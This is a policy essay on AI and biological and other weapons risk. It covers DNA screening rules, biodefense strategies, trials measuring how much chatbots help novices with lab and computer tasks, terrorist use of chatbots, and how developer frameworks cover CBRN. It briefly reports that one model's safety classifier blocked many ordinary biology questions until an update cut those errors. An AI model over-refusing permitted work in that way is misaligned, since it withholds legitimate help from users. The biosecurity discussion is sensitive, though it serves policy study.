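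The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that in June 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress for mandatory screening. Their support would be weak evidence by itself, because DNA suppliers would bear most of the burden, but many of those suppliers are asking for the same thing.

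American rules can't cover the whole market. ChinaTalk reports that about 34 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, and warns that customers could send their orders to countries with laxer rules. But Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers may adopt screening even without a treaty, to keep their access to American buyers. This seems plausible for a large exporter, but a supplier with no American customers would have little such incentive.

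### Research that stays on a computer

In July 2026, the White House took a similar approach to computational biology, placing controls where a design becomes a physical organism. Its Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* says this means work likely to give a biological agent certain dangerous properties, such as spreading more easily, if the consequences for society could be serious. The policy covers any biological agent, not only those on a list.

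The policy generally permits research that stays on a computer, so a federally funded team could train a model that designs viral proteins. But the team would need to consider the policy before making any of the proteins.

This is a reasonable place to draw the line, since a design can't infect anyone until somebody makes it, and a ban on design software would also obstruct the search for new drugs. But software is easy to copy, so the July policy is only as effective as the screening that comes after it. Someone without federal funding could use a published design tool and buy from an uncertified supplier, and neither the July policy nor the November one would require anyone to check the order.

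The government could still go further. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, notes that the White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology, including computational research. But this gives AI developers no new duties. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, wrote that the policy would hold "researchers, institutions and funders" accountable, as quoted in Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

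### Three strategies with several layers

Since any single check has gaps, several groups have proposed combining them. In August, RAND (2026) published a strategy with nine measures, based on a map of the steps from conceiving an attack to carrying it out. Three of the measures make dangerous information and AI tools harder to get, for example by protecting open-source models against misuse and vetting the people who use sensitive ones. A fourth extends product and customer screening to more of the biological materials an attacker would need. Three are meant to deter attacks through early warning, attribution (working out who was responsible) and a rapid response to outbreaks. The other two are to monitor how people use AI models in real time and to share warning signs among companies, agencies and governments.

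RAND matches these measures to different attackers. A lone attacker with little money may give up if he can't get information or materials. A state programme can probably get round such barriers, so RAND hopes that raising the cost of an attack and the chance of getting caught will discourage it.

The case for shared warnings is that an attacker may contact several AI companies and suppliers, none of which sees enough to become suspicious. Hersman and Nelson make much the same argument for combining company records with secret intelligence. RAND's version also includes DNA suppliers, but it needs a central system that no single company or agency can build. RAND cautions that some measures will take years to build and that several will work less well if the United States acts alone.

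*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, puts more weight on what happens after an attack. Governments have traditionally deterred attacks by threatening to punish the attacker. The United States has deliberately left open whether it would answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons, according to *Изкуственият интелект променя биологичните оръжия*, Dnes.bg's Bulgarian version of the *Foreign Affairs* essay. Threats like these do little to deter a small group that nobody can find. The alternative is to detect an outbreak, contain it and recover so quickly that an attacker gains little from causing it.

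The Belfer report has chapters on prevention, detection, attribution, readiness and response, and resilience. According to the essay, this would require the government to run a biological monitoring system and federal laboratories to analyse a new pathogen for signs of its origin, including traces of any AI model used to design it. Manufacturers would need contracts in place before an outbreak so that they could quickly make more tests, drugs and vaccines.

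The claim about deterrence is the weakest part of this strategy. Deterrence works only if attackers know about the defences, believe they work and care how many people they kill. Somebody who wanted to cause panic, or who expected to die, might attack anyway. But quick detection and treatment would still save lives, so the case for funding them doesn't depend on deterrence.

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a privately funded group of former senior policymakers, also saw a need for government spending. After a public meeting on 4 June 2026, it made AI the sixteenth technology priority in its Apollo Program for Biodefense. In *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*, the commission recommends that the United States invest in AI for disease surveillance, diagnostics, medical countermeasures and the investigation of attacks, as well as in model evaluation and better DNA screening.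 The commission can only recommend this spending, and Congress would still have to decide which of the sixteen priorities come first.

The table divides each strategy by who would have to do most of the work.

| Strategy | Developers | The state |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | Restrict dangerous information and tools, give vetted users managed access, monitor use, and share warning signs | Expand screening of materials, detect outbreaks early, identify attackers, respond quickly, and help build the system for sharing warnings |
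| Belfer Center | Reduce the biological risks of general-purpose models and biological AI tools | Monitor for new pathogens, trace their origin, and arrange contracts for tests, drugs and vaccines in advance |
| Bipartisan Commission | Keep strengthening safeguards, and let agencies examine advanced models | Give developers information about biological threats, and fund detection, medicines, investigation, model evaluation and screening |

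All of these strategies would keep safeguards on models. Five of RAND's nine measures depend at least partly on AI developers, and the commission thinks companies must keep strengthening their safeguards even though these will never be enough. The strategies therefore support spending more on defences outside the model, but not taking the money from what developers spend on their own safeguards.

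### Whether screening can keep up with AI design

One technical objection to DNA screening is that it relies on recognising sequences already known to be dangerous, while AI can help design sequences that look unlike anything in a database. According to the Hindustan Times, screening software missed some AI-redesigned proteins in computer tests published in *Science* in October 2025, but the researchers didn't show that these would be dangerous, and screening companies issued fixes before the study appeared.

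The repair is encouraging, but it happened because researchers found the problem and told the companies. An attacker would not warn them. Screening software therefore needs regular testing and updates, like antivirus software, and somebody has to pay for them. NIST's duties under the November policy include such testing, and NTI wants Congress to authorise NIST to test screening systems against AI-designed sequences. A fixed list of pathogens written into law would work much less well, because it would soon be out of date.

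Checks on customers are less vulnerable to this objection. A new design might get past the software, but it doesn't give the buyer a real laboratory or a credible employer. This is a good reason to verify every customer, not only those whose orders match a known threat. The November policy requires this of certified suppliers. An insider at a respected institution would still pass these checks, as well as those in AI companies' trusted-access programmes.

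Gronvall objects more broadly that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it from a supplier. She therefore considers screening necessary but only one tool among many. She would put more money into vaccines, hospital preparedness and other defences that work whether a pandemic is natural or deliberate.

The anthrax letters of 2001 support her point. Anthrax occurs in nature, so an attacker can obtain it without ordering synthetic DNA. The letters infected 22 people in the United States and killed five, and decontaminating postal buildings cost more than $200 million. About 32,000 people took preventive antibiotics, which might have protected them whatever the source of the bacteria. Antibiotics were already available because doctors need them for ordinary infections. For a new virus, there might be no effective drug, and many people could fall ill before a factory produced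 the first dose of vaccine.

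## How much AI adds to a would-be attacker's ability

A separate category for AI-assisted weapons, with its own tests and budget, makes sense only if models make attacks considerably more likely or more harmful. Supporters of the four views disagree about whether it is justified because they make different guesses about the size of this effect, known as uplift. People who think a chatbot can turn a beginner into a competent virologist will want strict rules for developers, while those who think it only saves an afternoon of searching will want to spend the money on vaccines.

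For a long time, most of the evidence came from written tests of the models. In early 2025, according to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Such tests don't measure how well a person could use the model's answers.

### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, help beginners in a real laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Earlier public laboratory studies were rare, and most were small or short.

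The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. The organisers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Everyone worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, with set goals but no instructions for reaching them. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

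Together, the tasks modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the people with AI models (5.2 per cent) completed all three, as did five of those without them (6.6 per cent).

This isn't good evidence that the models made people worse. Two more finishers in the model group would have put it ahead. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the groups ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with the models greatly reducing people's success, having no effect, or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the model group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

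The models look more useful when partial progress is counted. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and the model group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of them. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and the model group finished about six days sooner. The gap in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended nearly every session, but that comparison deserves less weight because it leaves out those who gave up, and access to a model may have affected who gave up. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the trial's organisers, describes the overall pattern as a positive trend that isn't statistically significant.

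The trial's funders included Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Each might have preferred a particular result, though probably not the same one. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the funders had no authority over the design, so neither had much chance to influence the result.

### What the best estimate allows one to conclude

After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model to get a more sensitive estimate than the core sequence could provide. They estimate that access to AI multiplied a beginner's chance of completing a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions hold, the true figure has a 95 per cent chance of lying in that range.

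If 20 of 100 beginners can complete a task using the internet, the best estimate is that 28 would complete it with AI, but anything from 15 to 52 is plausible. Because that range includes 20, the trial doesn't establish whether AI helped, though Hong and colleagues put the probability of at least some benefit at about 85 per cent. The trial makes a very large average effect, such as a fivefold increase, unlikely for this kind of beginner using these models.

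The same statistical model estimates an uplift of only 1.32 for the three core tasks together, and the interval again includes the possibility of no effect. If success on each task were independent, an uplift of 1.42 on each would multiply to nearly 2.9. The combined estimate is probably lower in part because the same few capable people tend to succeed at all the tasks.

The participants' work was also much easier than an attacker's would be. They didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. About 94 per cent still failed to complete the core sequence. But they were paid volunteers who worked four hours a day for eight weeks, whereas a committed attacker could spend years on the project or recruit friends. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

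### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, examines the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models to try to determine whether they failed because they were clumsy or because the models gave them wrong advice. Better models would probably help only a little if the problem was clumsiness, but the next generation might help a lot if it was wrong advice.

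Rodriguez and colleagues concentrated on the DNA assembly task, which begins with choosing parts and a method, which participants can do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but many of them had requested several parts, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people actually used in their last attempt and found that 27 used the wrong parts and another four had the right parts but the wrong method. Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

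On this count, the success rate for the hands-on work was 41 per cent, compared with 21 per cent on the original count. Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41 per cent as an upper limit, because the people with bad plans might also have failed at the bench. The figure comes from the model group alone, so it doesn't measure uplift. But it weakens the claim that a lack of manual skill explains most of the failures, since bad plans had already ruled out 31 people and only 17 failed after starting with a good one.

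Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most and cope better with badly written questions, so they think future trials could find greater uplift. This is a reasonable inference, but a correct plan does not ensure that a beginner will succeed in the lab, where more than half of those with a workable plan still failed.

### Larger effects on a screen

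*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect in a study done entirely on computers. Researchers from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that tests AI models, helped run it. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, calls this study and the laboratory trial the most rigorous attempts yet to bring empirical evidence to the debate.

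Zhang and colleagues used eight sets of biology tasks and two groups of people. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between tasks where they could use AI and tasks where they could use only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, typically did one long computing task each, either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

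After statistical adjustment, access to models raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, a factor of about three and a half. Zhang and colleagues describe the participants with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 2.63 to 6.87, well above 1, so chance is a poor explanation for the result. Other weaknesses of the study are that participants knew which condition they were in and that a few found some of the questions online.

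On one virology test, beginners with AI models scored 27.7 per cent, compared with 5.1 per cent for beginners without them and 22.2 per cent for experts. The comparison with experts may favour the beginners, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and couldn't use models, while the study generally gave beginners ample time. The models often scored higher alone than when beginners used them, which suggests that the beginners weren't using them as effectively as they could have.

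Models gave no benefit on one set of tasks, a virology design exercise, where people with AI scored 53.4 per cent and people without it scored 58.2 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the exercise supplied the key scientific paper at the start. If they are right, models helped with the other tasks partly by finding the right source, which a determined person could eventually do without AI. An accidental omission from the participants' instructions makes this result harder to interpret.

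### Why the screen and the bench differ

An expert wrote the questions in the computer study, so they already contained the technical terms and relevant facts. A beginner in the laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, work out what to ask, and recognise a bad answer. A test question also usually concerns one decision, while a laboratory task involves many decisions and movements, any of which can make it fail.

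The studies also differed in how well people did without AI. In the laboratory trial, more than half of the internet group grew cells, which left less room for a model to help. In the computer study, people without AI got only about one answer in 20 right.

Some of the difficulty lies in using the chatbot rather than in manual skill. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which nearly 1,300 people tried to identify the problem in medical scenarios and decide what to do about it. Those who used a chatbot did no better than those who used other methods, such as web searches, even though the models excel at standardised tests of medical knowledge. Participants often didn't know what information to give the model, and its answers mixed good recommendations with bad ones.

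That trial did not require manual lab skills. Even a model that can produce the right answer may therefore be of little use to a beginner who can't describe the problem. This barrier is probably less durable than a lack of manual skill, because people may get better at describing problems with practice and models may get better at prompting users for missing details.

### The argument about hands-on skill

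In *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, Olvera makes the sceptics' case well. Published instructions for most of the relevant techniques have existed for decades, so the hard part has always been tacit knowledge, the unwritten skill that people acquire by failing repeatedly next to someone who already has it. Olvera compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which people also learn by apprenticeship.

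Even moving a small amount of liquid accurately takes practice, and Olvera reports that students sometimes need more than 50 attempts. Biological materials are also fragile, so a small error can ruin the work. A model trained on text lacks this tacit knowledge because scientists didn't write it down. If this is right, AI has mostly made it easier to get written knowledge, which was already easy to get.

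The laboratory trial gives sceptics considerable support. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video can show what a movement should look like. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. The model group lost confidence in the models between weeks two and eight, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped them.

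Specialists had expected AI to help more than it did. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting). Hong and colleagues report a forecast that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the model group would complete the core sequence. Expert alarm is therefore fairly weak evidence of how much AI helps beginners.

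But one of the trial's results counts against the sceptics. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because it requires sterile technique and an eye for healthy cells, which people traditionally learn from a mentor, but most of the internet group managed it. A patient beginner can apparently acquire some tacit knowledge in a few weeks without a teacher.

The usual reply to the sceptics is that trials lag behind the newest models. Participants in the laboratory trial started with models such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, and had access to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. The results appeared about six months after the final session. Anthropic had the same problem with the long laboratory trial it supported.

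The reply is correct, but people can use it to dismiss any disappointing trial, because a newer model will nearly always exist by the time the results come out. It's more useful as the basis for a prediction. If Rodriguez and colleagues are right about wrong advice, a new trial should find the biggest improvement in DNA assembly, where the old models misled people about the plan, and less in tasks that depend mainly on manual skill. If beginners with 2026 models still did no better in a trial large enough to detect a difference, the sceptics would have by far the stronger case.

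Automation might eventually make hands-on skill less important, but Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* says there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself, bought the materials or made a dangerous biological agent in unsupervised experiments. It attributes the risk to "reduced friction", meaning that AI makes planning, troubleshooting and coordination easier. A sceptic could accept this and still argue that difficulty with these tasks was never the main obstacle to an attack.

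### What biological AI tools can design

*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a March 2025 report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, examined three harmful uses of biological AI tools: designing molecules such as toxins, making an existing pathogen more virulent, and designing a new virus from scratch.

*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* found that AI tools had limited ability to predict how a virus causes disease and how easily it spreads. Anyone trying to design a pandemic virus would need to know both.

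Seventeen months later, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute said that AI had helped them design a complete, working genome for the first time, according to Hindustan Times. Sixteen of their designs became viruses that infected and killed *E. coli* bacteria. Part of the Academies' assessment is now out of date, since the design of an entire virus is no longer hypothetical.

The bacterial study doesn't remove the limits that matter most for a pandemic. Viruses of this kind infect bacteria, not people, so researchers can safely test a design by seeing whether the bacteria die. They have no comparable way to test how well a new virus would spread among people. A designer of a human virus would therefore have to rely much more on prediction, which the Academies found the tools did poorly. Although the study is good evidence that design tools are improving quickly, it is weak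 evidence that they can design a virus capable of causing a pandemic.

A general-purpose model might be able to operate these tools on a beginner's behalf. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested this for RAND with seven models acting as agents. All seven could identify suitable tools for particular functions, and many scored around 80 per cent. They did worse when a question described a realistic project. In two case studies with simple tasks, agents could run the tools, but most sometimes failed, often because they mishandled data.

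The study measured what the agents could do, but it didn't measure uplift because it didn't compare people who had an agent with people who didn't. The results support little more than Lee and colleagues' conclusion that agents may make the tools easier for non-experts to use and that researchers should test the agents' design abilities more closely.

The studies differ on how much safeguards hinder users. Lee and colleagues found that the leading closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, frequently refused the riskier tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6 per cent of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty with the safeguards. The two studies used different tasks and partly different methods, so they may both be right. But developers can't rely on refusals to keep a beginner from getting help.

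### Skilled and well-funded attackers

Much of the public evidence on how AI could help expert teams consists of developers' statements about their own models. For example, Anthropic judged in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In August, according to Hindustan Times, the company said that Claude Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and provide operational support on others.

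These are a developer's claims, and they don't include an effect size from a controlled trial that outsiders could compare with the one for beginners. A reputation for dangerous ability might help Anthropic advertise how powerful its models are, but the claims also give the company a reason to restrict what it sells. They deserve some weight because Anthropic acted on them even though this made its product less useful. Fable 5's original classifiers blocked many ordinary biology questions, until an update cut those mistaken blocks by about 85 per cent.

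Experts probably benefit from AI in ways that beginners don't, because they can ask precise questions, spot wrong answers and carry out the physical work. Hong and colleagues suggest that this may be why other researchers have reported successful collaborations between AI and trained scientists. But experts may also be able to do most of the work without AI, so the uplift could be small even if the model's advice is excellent. Testing this requires giving trained biologists difficult but harmless tasks, with and without a model.

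### Which findings would justify which rules

Different findings would support different ways of naming the risk. The table sets out what each finding would justify if good studies established it.

| Finding | What it would justify |
|---|---|
| Large trials with current models find no meaningful uplift for beginners or experts | No separate AI category, with the money going to defences against all biological threats |
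| Uplift remains uncertain while models improve | A tracked category or standing priority, so that developers test every major new model |
| Beginners succeed much more often in the laboratory | A capability threshold in law, with safeguards required of every developer whose model crosses it |
| Expert teams gain much more than beginners | A definition that covers help to experts, with strict vetting and strong protection against theft of the model |
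| Biological AI tools can reliably predict how a new virus would affect people | Rules that cover those tools directly, since laws for general-purpose models can miss them |

For beginners, the evidence so far best supports compulsory testing. The interval runs from a modest loss to more than a doubling, which is too wide to declare the models either safe or dangerous, so measurement should continue. The computer study strengthens the case for testing because it found that models can supply knowledge beginners lack, though it can't by itself establish that beginners will make anything with that knowledge.

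Required testing would also have to include trials in which people do laboratory work, since Anthropic's newer models already pass most of its quick tests. These trials are too slow to repeat before every release, so a sensible rule might require quick tests for each model and a laboratory trial at longer intervals.

Safeguards can be worth having before anyone proves that uplift is large, if they are cheap compared with the harm they might prevent. Suppose 100 beginners attempt an attack over ten years, each has a one in 10,000 chance of success without AI, and a successful attack would kill a million people. An uplift of 1.42 would then add about 4,200 expected deaths. If each beginner's chance without AI were one in ten million, the same uplift would add about four. The laboratory trial can help estimate the multiplier, but not how many people will attempt an attack or how likely they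 would be to succeed without AI. A government needs all three figures to set a budget, and estimating the last two depends more on intelligence and judgement than on tests of models.

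## Whether the category should be biology first or cover every weapon type

Those three figures differ by weapon type, and the uplift trials described above covered only biology. Some specialists think testing should concentrate on pathogens that could cause a pandemic, because a small group could make little else that might kill as many people. Others want separate tests for each kind of weapon, including chemical agents and ordinary bombs, which they think attackers are more likely to use.

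### The case for putting pandemics first

In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University set out a detailed biology-first case. They argue that testing a model for every biological accident or crime it might contribute to would be very hard. They would start with abilities that could help someone create a pathogen that spreads, whether it causes a pandemic in people or a similar outbreak in animals or plants. Toxins and pathogens that don't spread can hurt large groups of people, but they describe that harm as "self-limited". A pandemic can overwhelm hospitals and force governments into severe containment measures, which do harm of their own.

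Pannu and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from traditional biosafety, which focuses more on smaller, more common accidents. They also criticise official lists of dangerous pathogens for creating a false sense of security. A testing programme limited to pandemic risks could have the same effect, although they ask only that testers address those risks first.

In *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, Hopkins argues that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests models for national security risks, should decide which outcomes matter most, work out which abilities could lead to them, and only then design tests. She warns that running dozens of broad biosecurity tests would be hard to sustain and could draw attention to lesser risks. She also wants staff who understand both AI and biology, and such people are scarce.

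Testers who focused on the worst possible harm would have to look beyond chatbots. Hopkins thinks some biological AI tools could make the worst attack worse, for example by designing a pathogen that existing drugs can't treat. Evo 2, the largest such tool when she wrote, took about 2.25 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is less than a quarter of the EU's threshold and far below the one in the American state laws. A biology-first rule that copied those thresholds would miss some of the tools most important to cover.

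Both works rank biological risks against each other, and neither argues against testing AI models for chemical or nuclear risks. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI Chem-Bio AI Model RFI* (2024) bears more directly on whether biology should come first. It advised the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, that the institute's definition of chemical and biological AI models included many that couldn't cause serious public harm, particularly on the scale of a pandemic, and that not all of them would need safety measures.

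### What groups have attempted

People who prefer a broad category reply that attackers use the weapons they can get, which are seldom the deadliest. Hersman and Nelson accuse the field of fixating on a lone person making a virus. They call other AI-enabled threats "more probable" but give no figures. The best available evidence is what armed groups have done.

In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, several people who work on biological risks bring up Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose members released sarin on three Tokyo commuter lines in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. This is an odd example of biological risk because sarin is a chemical weapon. The cult had also tried to use biological agents, but isn't known to have killed anyone with them.

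Both sides can cite the Aum Shinrikyo case. A testing system limited to viruses would not have covered the group's most notorious attack, which used nerve gas. But although an organised group released the gas on crowded trains, the attack killed 13 people, far fewer than a pandemic would kill.

The most detailed evidence about AI comes from a University of Cambridge study of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, published in July 2026. Antonia Juelich conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, they said both main factions had used chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to help design explosive devices, troubleshoot weapons, plan attacks and review them afterwards. Foreign jihadists trained selected commanders, and each faction set up a special unit to question the models and pass the answers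 up the chain of command.

Boko Haram still uses AI for conventional weapons and tactics, though some former members were open to mass-casualty weapons. The study therefore supports the claim that groups turn to AI for bombs and tactics before pathogens. But the study covers only one group, which was already making bombs before it had chatbots.

The study is much weaker evidence of how much the chatbots helped. Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* points out that the 93-page report contains no platform records or forensic evidence linking the group to the models. Juelich acknowledges that she couldn't corroborate several claims or determine whether AI measurably improved the group's capabilities. Lower-ranking fighters generally couldn't use the tools, so some of the people she interviewed may have been repeating what others told them.

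Other extremists are also experimenting with AI. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that researchers at Moonshot, which works against online threats, saw extremists on Telegram sharing the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) counts more than 30 public cases in which AI assisted terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence, and links them to more than 70 deaths, though some or all of those deaths might have happened without AI.

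Any list of weapons would also miss some of Boko Haram's methods. A test on explosives would cover bomb design but not advice on how many fighters to send on a raid. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, complains that AI companies concentrate on catastrophic weapons, cyberattacks and rogue AI and pay too little attention to terrorists. To address that complaint, a framework would have to start from what attackers do, whatever materials they use.

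### How the ranking depends on a guess

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows why the two sides can look at the same history and disagree. Suppose a chemical attack has a 20 per cent chance of happening in the next ten years and would kill 100 people. The expected number of deaths is 20. Suppose also that a deliberate pandemic would kill a million people. The table shows the pandemic's expected deaths at different assumed probabilities.

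| Assumed chance of a deliberate pandemic in ten years | Expected deaths from the pandemic | Expected deaths from the chemical attack | Which ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | Biology |
| 1 in 50,000 | 20 | 20 | Neither |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 20 | Chemistry |

We can't tell from history which row is right. No terrorist has caused a pandemic in the past 50 years, but the probability of that would be 99.5 per cent if the chance of one were 1 in 1,000 per decade, and still more than half if the chance were 1 in 10. Expert opinion doesn't settle the matter either. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, sees no scientific consensus yet on how much risk AI poses in biology, according to a Financial Times article carried by The Irish Times.

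This uncertainty tends to favour putting biology first. If the top and bottom rows of the table seem equally likely to be right, the average chance of a pandemic is about 1 in 2,000 and the expected deaths are about 500. To put chemistry first, someone would have to be confident that a deliberate pandemic is extremely unlikely, because in this example a chemical attack would have to be more than 10,000 times as probable.

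But expected deaths are a poor guide to which weapon type to test next. A developer that has already run 30 biology tests may learn far more from its first serious test on chemical weapons than from another on biology. The ranking also leaves out how much AI adds to each danger. If chatbots made chemical attacks much easier and pandemics only slightly easier to cause, chemical weapons could account for a larger share of the extra deaths due to AI than of total deaths.

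### What the frameworks name and what developers test

Many frameworks name more weapons than developers are known to test for. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for biology and chemistry together, but ConductAtlas' *OpenAI GPT-5.5 System Card* reports that the company's adversarial testing of that model focused on cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI may have tested chemistry without making it a focus. The Irish Times reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are all doing more biological testing.

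The table compares the weapons each document covers with the testing known from public accounts. Companies may also run tests they don't publicise.

| Framework or law | Weapons in its thresholds or definition | Known testing and reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Chemical and biological | Chemical and biological tests, reported in system cards; nuclear assessments with a US government agency |
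| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Chemical and biological | Biological tests |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | All four CBRN weapons | Biological tests |
| Google's Frontier Safety Framework | All four | Biological tests |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | All four | Large developers choose their own tests and publish summaries |
| EU code of practice | All four | Developers must assess CBRN as one risk and report to the AI Office |
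| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | All four | At first, developers had to report only biological results |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Chemical, biological and nuclear, plus missiles | None required, because it is guidance |

None of these documents lists conventional explosives among the weapons it covers. California's law would count a foreseeable and material risk that a model would give expert-level help with a chemical attack that killed 60 people as a catastrophic risk, but not the same risk of help with a bomb that killed 60, at least under the definition's weapons provision.

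Developers nevertheless train their models to refuse many questions about bombs. Tech Against Terrorism published a benchmark in July 2026 that put almost 2,500 questions based on real terrorist uses to 27 models. The models refused about 80 per cent of the questions on explosives, but only about a third of those on improvised chemical weapons. Most of the frameworks cover chemical weapons and none covers explosives, so whether a framework covers a weapon is a poor guide to how models respond to questions about it. The models may refuse fewer of the chemical questions because developers wrote their chemical thresholds with mass casualties in mind and regard improvised weapons as too small to count.

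The benchmark's averages include two models with their safety controls removed, so they don't describe any particular company's product. Tech Against Terrorism judged about a third of all answers to be more useful than what a web search easily finds, but it didn't test whether people could use them. It also used single questions in English, which it says makes the results a conservative lower bound.

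### Nuclear weapons and dirty bombs

Outsiders have particular difficulty judging how well developers handle nuclear risks. Anthropic's thresholds leave these risks out, and Pannu and colleagues report that the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, listed chemical, biological and cyber capabilities as its special focus. There is a reasonable case for testing models less for nuclear risks, because a group that wants a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which a chatbot can't supply.

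Anthropic also works on nuclear risk by assessing its models with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Energy Department. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* explains that nuclear weapons information is so sensitive that a private company would struggle to evaluate the risk alone. Anthropic and the NNSA worked with the department's national laboratories to build a classifier that distinguishes worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The classifier was 96 per cent accurate in preliminary testing, and Anthropic has used it on real conversations with Claude.

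That score measures the classifier, not how much the model could help somebody build a weapon. The announcement gives no score for the model itself. The secrecy is sensible because a detailed result could help an attacker, but it means the public can't compare models on nuclear risk as it can on some biology tests.

Radiological weapons get even less separate attention. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) reports that Anthropic was developing a way to block worrying nuclear conversations, including ones that could help someone build a dirty bomb, which uses conventional explosives to spread radioactive material. The company therefore seems to treat radiological devices as part of its nuclear work, although their materials are easier to obtain, since hospitals and factories use radioactive sources that are less tightly held than bomb-grade uranium. A dirty bomb also requires explosives,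 and none of the frameworks in the table names them.

### Whether one label can hide an untested weapon

A CBRN heading can make readers think a developer has tested for all four types of weapon. The 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 has a section on CBRN evaluations, but Anthropic focused the section's threat models on biological risks, and none of the listed tests is specifically about chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

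Anthropic's headings have since become more accurate. In February 2026, Anthropic still gave its conclusions for Claude Opus 4.6 under a heading that named all four hazards. A later card used the label "CB" and gave chemical risk its own heading. Under the new label, radiological and nuclear weapons fall outside the company's main thresholds, but California's law still requires Anthropic to address them in its separate compliance framework.

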